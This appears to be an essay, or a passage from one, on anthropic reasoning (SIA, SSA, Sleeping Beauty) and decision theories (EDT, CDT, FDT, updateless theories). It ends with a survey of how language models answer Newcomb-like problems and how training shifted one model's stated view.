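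He also argues that Bostrom cannot apply the method consistently. Suppose instead that God creates a million people however the coin lands, and that all of them wear red on heads but only one does on tails. Bostrom agrees that finding yourself in red should now make you very confident of heads. He thinks science depends on such inferences, because in a large enough universe somebody will make every possible observation, even if only by accident, so we need to favour theories on which observations like ours are common. But if the reference class includes only people with your exact evidence, your credence in heads stays at 1/2, as in the ten-person version. To avoid this, Bostrom would need a wider class here than in the almost identical earlier case.

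Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough. In their example, Alice was born in Wales, has spent her life in a cell, and wonders whether Wales has more people than the United States. If she starts by treating every division of the two populations as equally likely, her birth in Wales raises the probability that Wales is larger from 1/2 to 3/4. Widening the class to the United Kingdom and North America changes the formula but not what she learns about the relative sizes of Wales and the United States. This is a good answer when the proportions are unknown, but it does not settle Carlsmith's coin toss with chimpanzees, where each hypothesis fixes all the numbers and your credence in heads still depends on whether the reference class includes chimpanzees.

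Like SSA, Brewer and colleagues' theory favors solipsism, a consequence that Carlsmith holds against SSA. If the alternative is that your reference class contains 100 billion people, the relative odds that you are the only person rise by a factor of 100 billion. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that solipsism best predicts your evidence when they apply their theory to the question of who is conscious.

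### Killing and never creating

Carlsmith borrows an argument from Stuart Armstrong based on two cases that end with the same people alive. In the first, God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a fair coin. On heads he kills the people in blue, and on tails he kills the person in red. A bell then signals that the killing is over, and you are still alive. In the second case, God creates only the person in red on heads and only the nine in blue on tails.

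On SIA, the probability of heads is 10% in both cases, since there is one person in your situation on heads and nine on tails. On SSA, it is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. Before the killing, you had a 10% chance of being the person in red, and surviving doesn't change that because either colour had an even chance of surviving. But if the others never existed, then on SSA you were certain to exist whichever way the coin fell. Carlsmith finds it hard to believe that this difference should matter. Armstrong later changed his mind, for reasons to do with decision theory.

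Cian Dorr makes a similar argument about Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the experimenters wake her on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, but if it lands heads, they ring a bell an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. When she wakes, each combination of day and coin result has a probability of 1/4. If the hour passes without a bell, she can rule out the combination of Tuesday and heads, which leaves her credence in heads at 1/3. SSA also gives 1/3 if her reference class includes all these wakings. But if the experimenters never wake her on Tuesday after heads, SSA gives 1/2.

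Carlsmith argues that SSA wrongly treats your existence as guaranteed. Suppose God creates one person on heads and a million on tails, and the coin lands tails. Bob, one of the million, assumes he would also have existed on heads, and Alice, another, assumes the same about herself. At most one of them can be right, because God would have created only one person on heads, and that person might have been Cheryl.

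An advocate of SSA can reasonably reply that Bob does exist, so if the coin in fact landed heads, he is the person who was created. Credences concern what is actually the case, not what would have happened had the coin landed differently. Carlsmith admits that he has no firm view about how this dispute over the word "if" would end. But the same reasoning seems to give the wrong answer when people are killed rather than created. Suppose God kills 99 of 100 people if a coin lands heads and only one if it lands tails, and you survive. It is just as true that if the coin landed heads, you are the one who survived, but your survival is evidence for tails. The advocate of SSA still needs a reason to treat being created differently from being spared.

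### Infinite worlds and enormous numbers

SIA's worst problems concern infinity. A world with infinitely many people in your situation outweighs every finite world, as long as its prior probability is above zero. SIA therefore seems to make you certain that the universe is infinite, although cosmologists regard the question as open. SSA makes you certain that the universe is finite once you know you are one of a finite number of people, because those people would be a vanishing share of an infinite reference class. Carlsmith concedes that SSA's problem may be less serious.

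SIA then gives you no way to tell which infinite world you are in. Suppose God creates an endless line of people. On heads, one in every million gets a red jacket and the rest get blue, and on tails everyone gets red. Seeing that your jacket is red should surely favour tails, but SIA multiplies each prior by the number of people in red, which is infinite either way, so it gives no answer. SSA fails here too, because it has to divide infinity by infinity. You could compare the density of red jackets in larger and larger regions of space, but then your credence would depend on how far apart people stood, and in some worlds the density might never converge.

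The Self-Indication Assumption also has trouble with large finite numbers. Someone might suggest that there are hidden realms, as many as Graham's number, each full of people having your exact experiences. Graham's number is too large to express in ordinary notation, and it is hard to see how your prior could be small enough to offset the weight the assumption gives to so many people. Carlsmith compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a benefit so large that even a tiny chance of it dominates your decision. That problem is unsolved too, and he does not think it refutes the view that saving more lives is better than saving fewer.

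Christiano also raised with Carlsmith the problem of how to count observers. If you gradually split a computer running a mind into two thinner computers doing the same calculation, it is unclear when one observer becomes two. Carlsmith expects most theories to face this problem, since even Sleeping Beauty requires counting wakings.

SIA might also make false predictions. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that it favours a crowded universe, whereas we see no sign of aliens. To explain this, a follower of SIA would need something that suppresses observers, such as the destructive infections that the paper models. But SIA counts only people with our evidence, which includes seeing no aliens, so it favours worlds where many civilisations reach our stage without seeing one another.

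Something must prevent lifeless matter from regularly giving rise to civilisations that spread visibly through space. Katja Grace drew the unwelcome conclusion that SIA suggests this obstacle lies ahead of us, because more people like us will exist if it comes after our stage than if it comes before. Adelstein replies that if the universe contains infinitely many people either way, an early obstacle and a late one leave the same number. But if all infinite populations count as equal, SIA also loses its reason to favour tails when you see a red jacket in the endless line. Carlsmith is unsure what SIA implies about the real world and advises caution in applying it.

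### Accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher

Carlsmith nonetheless thinks we should be open to the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion, though he stops short of accepting it. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics. If the value of a population is the total welfare of its members, then a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one of people with excellent lives. Some philosophers have adopted very strange theories to avoid this conclusion. Carlsmith suspects that in both debates, rejecting a simple theory because of one bad implication may be worse than accepting the implication.

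The comparison will not reassure anyone who rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion. Carlsmith concedes that proof of a finite universe would strongly tempt us to abandon SIA, whereas no discovery in physics could refute a theory of value.

Adelstein goes further and denies that the philosopher's reasoning is especially counterintuitive. He imagines an enormous number of eggs. On one hypothesis they all hatch into people, and on the other only a few million do. If you hatch, you seem to have strong evidence for the first hypothesis. That would be obvious if everyone had spent a few seconds inside the egg thinking about their chances, and he doubts those seconds could matter. He also accepts that SIA gives you strong reason to believe that every possible person exists, and points to views that might independently imply this, such as David Lewis's theory that all possible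 worlds are real. A critic can reply that an egg exists before it hatches, whereas a merely possible person does not exist. Whether this difference matters is much the same question as whether killing someone differs from never creating them.

Carlsmith's best argument is that a third theory would have trouble doing better. Suppose such a theory gives heads a probability of 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, as Dorr's argument seems to require. If tails produces a million wakings instead of two, the same reasoning gives heads a probability of about one in a million. This is the Presumptuous Philosopher's inference with wakings in place of observers. With infinitely many wakings, the reasoning leads towards certainty of tails. A theory could stop this only by making each extra waking count for less, and that seems arbitrary too.

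### Theories that limit the effect of numbers

In 2006 Radford Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning, in which you take into account everything you know, down to the smallest memory, but only in the form "someone has exactly these memories". If a world contains *N* people and each has a tiny chance *ε* of having your memories, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*. While *Nε* is small, this is roughly *Nε*, so doubling the population doubles the probability, as on SIA. Once *Nε* is large, the probability is close to 1 and adding more people makes almost no difference.

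This avoids the pull towards infinity but creates a problem in very large universes. If somebody is certain to have your memories whichever theory is true, your memories are not evidence for one theory over another. Neal sets aside worlds that large. Carlsmith, following Dorr and Frank Arntzenius, considers this unjustified.

Neal's theory also depends on details that seem irrelevant. If Beauty's two wakings after tails are exactly alike, her credence in heads is 1/2. Adding the silver-and-gold coin lowers it to 2/5. With *k* equally likely things to see at each waking, it is 1/(3 − 1/*k*), which approaches 1/3 as *k* grows. So for people with ordinary, detailed memories, the theory gives much the same answers as SIA unless the universe is enormous. Brewer and colleagues reject the theory partly because it leads to conclusions like the Presumptuous Philosopher's.

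The universal distribution makes extra people count for less in another way. It weights a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that would output your observations, and each extra symbol reduces the weight by a fixed factor. Its advocates usually assume that part of the program simulates a world and another part picks out an observer in it. In Carlsmith's toy version, the observers are in numbered rooms, and the program has to specify a room's number in binary. If each digit divides the weight by three, you are three times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 2, and 27 times as likely as in room 10. The weights shrink fast enough that their sum is finite even with infinitely many rooms.

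The theory can therefore handle infinite worlds, and it limits the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence. But it does so by treating people with identical experiences unequally because of something like the number on their door. Carlsmith found this very hard to accept. He also thought nobody could say what the theory implies in real cases, because nobody knows which program is shortest. He remained open to the universal distribution as a model of ideal reasoning in general, but doubted it helps much with anthropics.

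*Against Self-Location* (2024) rejects the attempt to find the right theory, arguing that there is no rationally compelling way to assign credences that are purely about who or where you are. Drawing conclusions about physics from such credences would then be presumptuous whichever theory you used. Carlsmith generally answers attempts to avoid presumptuousness with the case in which there are a million people whichever way the coin lands. If seeing a red jacket tells you nothing about the coin in that case, it is hard to see how observations could support any theory of a very large universe. The 2024 article leaves open whether much of this reasoning could be reconstructed with a different kind of self-locating credence.

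## Policies chosen in advance, and bets when you do not know who you are

The case that troubles Carlsmith most about EDT is XOR blackmail, named after the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. A predictor known for her honesty and accuracy finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether you would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if you have termites or you will pay, but not both. The letter, which explains this rule, has just arrived.

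Now that you have the letter, paying would mean you have no termites, and refusing would mean you have them. A follower of EDT compares losing $1,000 with losing $1 million, and pays. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the reasoning is the same however well you know your own motives.

But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them. If you would pay, you get the letter whenever your house has no termites, and you lose an average of $10,000 to termites and $990 to the predictor. If you would refuse, you get the letter only when you have termites, and you lose an average of just the $10,000. So before any letter arrived, even a follower of EDT would want to commit to refusing.

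Carlsmith finds paying for good news about the past more reasonable in a variant where a more aggressive predictor writes to everyone once a year. If she predicted that you would pay, she left your house alone, and if she predicted that you would refuse, she put termites in it. A follower of CDT ignores the letter and gets termites every year, while a follower of EDT pays and never gets them. The predictor has again acted before you read the letter, but in this case a policy of paying keeps termites away, whereas in the original case it only brought more letters.

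### Functional and updateless theories

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use XOR blackmail to argue for a third theory. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of the decision procedure you share with copies and predictors. You consider only what depends on that output, whereas under EDT you consider every correlation between your act and the rest of the world.

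Their example is two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If both compute 6,288 + 1,048, their answers agree because they depend on the same sum. If both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo. An accurate predictor is like a calculator doing the same sum as you, but termites and smoking lesions are not. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing, smoking, and refusing to pay for the letter. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give another case in which EDT mismanages the news, and say that FDT's flaws, whatever they are, have a different source.

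FDT also treats observations differently from CDT and EDT. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega puts $1 million in the second only if it predicts that you will take that box alone when you see it full. You see the million. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since the money is already there. FDT recommends following the procedure that does best on average, because Omega predicted what your procedure would do on seeing a full box before deciding whether to fill it. If Omega is right 99% of the time, a procedure that takes one box gets an average of about $990,000 in Yudkowsky and Soares's model, while one that takes both gets about $11,000. FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000, even though you can already see the million.

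An updateless decision theory follows the policy you would have committed to before learning some of what you now know. Such theories can recommend one-boxing and cooperating with your twin without appealing to control over the past, because you would have wanted to adopt these policies in advance. Carlsmith therefore suspects that talk of such control may be optional.

FDT has the same difficulty as Carlsmith's argument about the twins, because using it requires working out what would happen if a fixed procedure gave an answer it cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and call this gap the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. They regard the problem as technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

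### Giving up a sure gain

In a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert with no cash. A selfish driver will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. Once they arrive, she cannot make him pay. According to both CDT and EDT, he should then keep the money, because he is already safe.

Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time and dying is as bad as losing $1 million. Someone who would pay has an expected loss of $10,990, mostly from the 1% chance that the driver misjudges him and leaves him behind, compared with $990,000 for someone who would not pay. Carlsmith would happily pay. In the desert, he would even strap on a bomb set to blow off his arm if he broke his word. He would therefore rather learn to keep such commitments without the bomb.

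In the counterfactual mugging, Omega commits to a plan before finding out whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even. If the digit is odd, it will ask you for $1,000. If the digit is even, it will give you $1 million, provided it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, and Omega asks for the money. Paying now brings you nothing, but before you knew the digit, a policy of paying was worth half of $1 million minus half of $1,000, or $499,500. Carlsmith uses a digit of pi instead of a coin to make it harder to justify paying as a gift to versions of yourself in other possible worlds.

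Deterrence can require a much larger sacrifice. In one example, aliens will stay away if they predict that you would respond to an invasion by destroying the world. You would rather live under their rule than die, but you would much rather be free. A policy of destroying the world if they invade looks good in advance, but if the aliens invade anyway, following it means killing everyone to prevent something that has already happened.

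The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs in 2019. Under this principle, if you are certain what each option would give you, you should choose the one that gives you the most. Paying the driver, paying Omega and leaving the visible $1,000 behind all seem to violate it.

Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but does not think violating it is a decisive objection. Everyone agrees it is better to be the kind of person who pays, and worth committing to pay if you can. He thinks the remaining dispute may be largely about whether to call the payment itself rational. He also warns one-boxers against relying on the principle, because it implies that you should go back to the attic for the $1,000 as soon as you have opened the opaque box.

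### Is refusing to pay a possible outcome?

In the notes he sent to Carlsmith, Soares denies that he gives up a guaranteed payoff. If the driver predicts accurately, nobody reaches the city and then refuses to pay. Imagining that you refuse there is like imagining that you defect while your twin cooperates. People who would refuse die in the desert, so Soares compares paying with dying, even when he is at the cash machine. He likens the case to a puzzle in which you can choose a cookie or a bonk on the head, but one premise is that you will choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would contradict that premise, so you need to know what happens to people who contradict it.

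Real drivers make mistakes, so Soares splits the problem into cases. Suppose the driver reasons correctly about you 95% of the time and guesses at random the other 5%, so she is right 97.5% of the time. If she guessed, everyone agrees you should keep the money. If she reasoned correctly, refusing would have left you in the desert. Soares holds that CDT, EDT and his own theory all combine the cases the same way, so they can disagree only about what to do when the prediction is perfect.

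Carlsmith replied that a believer in Guaranteed Payoffs might find this worse than the original offence, since Soares now seems to be saying something false about what would happen if you walked away. Soares accepted this as a fair objection. Carlsmith also pointed out that a driver who tossed a coin and got lucky would be right too, so it matters whether her prediction was sensitive to what you would do, not just whether it was correct. Soares agreed.

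Carlsmith then suggested that someone in the city might answer that they are alive and at the cash machine, so if they walk away, they must be in the case where the prediction did not depend on them. In that case, walking away is the right choice. Soares conceded that a consistent theory could say this, but argued that its followers would expect to die the next time they were stranded, and would pay in advance to become people who pay. He also thought they wrongly treated the driver's accuracy as something they controlled. Carlsmith was still confused about this, and it reminded him of the practice lives in which abstaining from smoking seemed to control how common the lesion was.

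Soares's argument from cases works against EDT only if the probability of each case stays the same whatever you do, and a follower of EDT has no reason to grant this. A follower of EDT weights each case by its probability given the act, and if you refuse once you are in the city, the driver must have guessed.

### Where the policy should start

Carlsmith's doubt about updateless theories is that nobody has said which state of knowledge you should choose the policy from. You could go back to just before the aliens invaded, to your childhood, when you may have held a religion you now reject, or even to an imaginary soul waiting to be born. But someone would have to decide what that soul believes and whether it knows any logic. In the counterfactual mugging, there may never have been a time when you knew about Omega's offer but not the digit. Under the theory, you would then follow a policy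 chosen from a state of knowledge that nobody has ever had.

Even if you had the right starting point, you might not be able to work out which policy is best from there. Perhaps the hitchhiker should pay, or perhaps he should commit never to get into the car, so that his younger self will be less tempted to make foolish trips into the desert. Guaranteed Payoffs at least ruled out throwing away value for certain, and Carlsmith worries that without it almost anything could turn out to be good policy.

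Later work does not seem to have removed the doubt. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, wrote in September 2023 that it had replaced one major open problem with many, and that he was unsure whether it was on the right track. A commenter quotes him on the LessWrong post *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*.

The difficulty is smaller in a formal game, which has a definite beginning. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that forgetful AI agents should judge their choices as they would before the game starts, even if they can control only their current move. The Sleeping Beauty problem also has a definite beginning, on Sunday before the coin toss.

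### Beauty's bets

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that costs her $10 if the coin landed tails, and that she cares about her total winnings. On Sunday she can work out that the bet must pay $20 on heads for her to break even, because she will lose $10 twice if the coin lands tails but win only once if it lands heads.

When she wakes, her minimum price depends on her credence in heads and her decision theory. If she follows CDT, she treats her decision at any other waking as fixed and counts only the $10 she might lose now. If she follows EDT, she expects to decide the same way at both wakings and counts the $20 she might lose in total.

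| | Credence in heads 1/3 | Credence in heads 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $20 | $10 |
| EDT | $40 | $20 |

A follower of EDT with a credence of 1/3 in heads demands $40, because a one-third chance of $40 balances a two-thirds chance of losing $20. She bets like someone who considers only one bet and has a credence of 1/5 in heads. SSA does not always avoid this, because in Dorr's version with the bell it also gives heads 1/3, so a follower of EDT would again demand $40.

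A bookmaker can make her lose money however the coin lands. On Sunday he offers a bet that wins her $26 on heads and loses her $25 on tails, and she accepts because the coin is fair. At each waking he offers a bet that loses her $30 on heads and wins her $10 on tails. She gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice if the coin landed tails, so she expects to gain about $3.33 and accepts. She ends up $4 poorer on heads and $5 poorer on tails. On Sunday she could have seen that the waking bets would lose her $5 on average, and she would have wanted to commit to refusing them.

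A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reports that Dutch book arguments generally favour a credence of 1/3, but that a halfer may be able to resist them by adopting EDT. It shows that when the payoffs from separate decisions add up, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected total, whereas a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) uses the same kind of argument against EDT.

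Carlsmith responds by keeping the credence of 1/3 and betting according to the policy. If you want to take one box when both are transparent, you can take it without persuading yourself that you can't see inside. Similarly, Beauty can accept $20 without changing her mind about the coin. One reader objected that it is strange to hold a credence you should not bet on. Carlsmith answered that his arguments for SIA, such as the one about the bell, don't depend on EDT, and that when he wonders whether there are countless copies of him, he wants to know what is true. His answer is reasonable, but it makes his account of betting depend on the updateless theory whose starting point he cannot specify.

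Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, looks for the right decision directly, without using anthropic probabilities. He describes his theory as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory, and notes that followers of SIA and SSA can calculate different probabilities and still always make the same choices. The right decision depends on what Beauty values. If she cared about her average winnings per waking instead of the total, she would break even at $10. Carlsmith sees the appeal but prefers to keep beliefs and values separate, since believing that a dog exists is different from loving it. He also points out that choosing a policy still requires probabilities for the possible worlds, and that anthropic questions may arise in assigning them.

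The remaining option is to choose an anthropic theory that fits your decision theory. In *Anthropics*, a comment on the EA Forum, Tristan Cook pairs CDT with SIA, and EDT with a version of SSA whose reference class contains only people with your exact evidence. These are the two $20 entries in the table. Cook would rather follow Armstrong, but if he had to choose a traditional theory, he would take this narrow version of SSA because he prefers decision theories that treat you as choosing for all your copies.

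In Carlsmith's first jacket case, with one red jacket on heads and ten on tails, this narrow version leaves your credence in heads at 1/2. Cook's pairing still produces sensible bets if you care about everyone in red. A $10 loss on tails then counts ten times, so you demand $100 on heads, as you would for a single bet with a credence of 1/11 in heads. But if you care only about your own money, you will accept $10 on heads. The pairing therefore works only for people who care about their copies' winnings, which is a natural assumption for Beauty's two wakings but less so for ten strangers.

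### How language models answer

Developers can copy a program or run it in simulation to see what it will do, so AI systems could face these cases literally. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and another 130 ask for the model's own view. By August 2026, the 407 questions had become too easy to separate the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

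The 2024 work also found that more capable models were more likely to one-box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal test from early 2026 in which seven leading models all chose one box and gave heads a probability of 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty. With ordinary EDT, those answers would lead to the $40 price. But the models also favoured smoking in the lesion case, which suggests something closer to FDT. When the prize in the opaque box fell from $1 million to $1,001, only two models switched to taking both boxes. EDT itself recommends switching unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time, though the post treats it as a sign that a model was not reasoning from principle.

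Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment that trained the model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. The researchers scored each answer by how well it would do on average against the others in its batch. Under that rule a defector never scores below the batch average, so training rewarded defection even though the copies would all have done better by cooperating. Afterwards Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not have this training, each chose FDT in all 100 trials. The experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it would be when training commercial models.

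Models' behavior in a game can also differ from what they say about decision theories. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%. Some models responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so their cooperation was not always based on a real correlation.

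Carlsmith now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude. In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that advanced AI systems will face philosophical questions that people cannot answer for them. He mentions decision theory, where the wrong approach could have catastrophic effects in conflicts and negotiations. He doesn't think we need to solve such problems before building these systems. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become able to reason about philosophy in ways people would endorse on reflection, but thinks it will be harder to make sure that they do.
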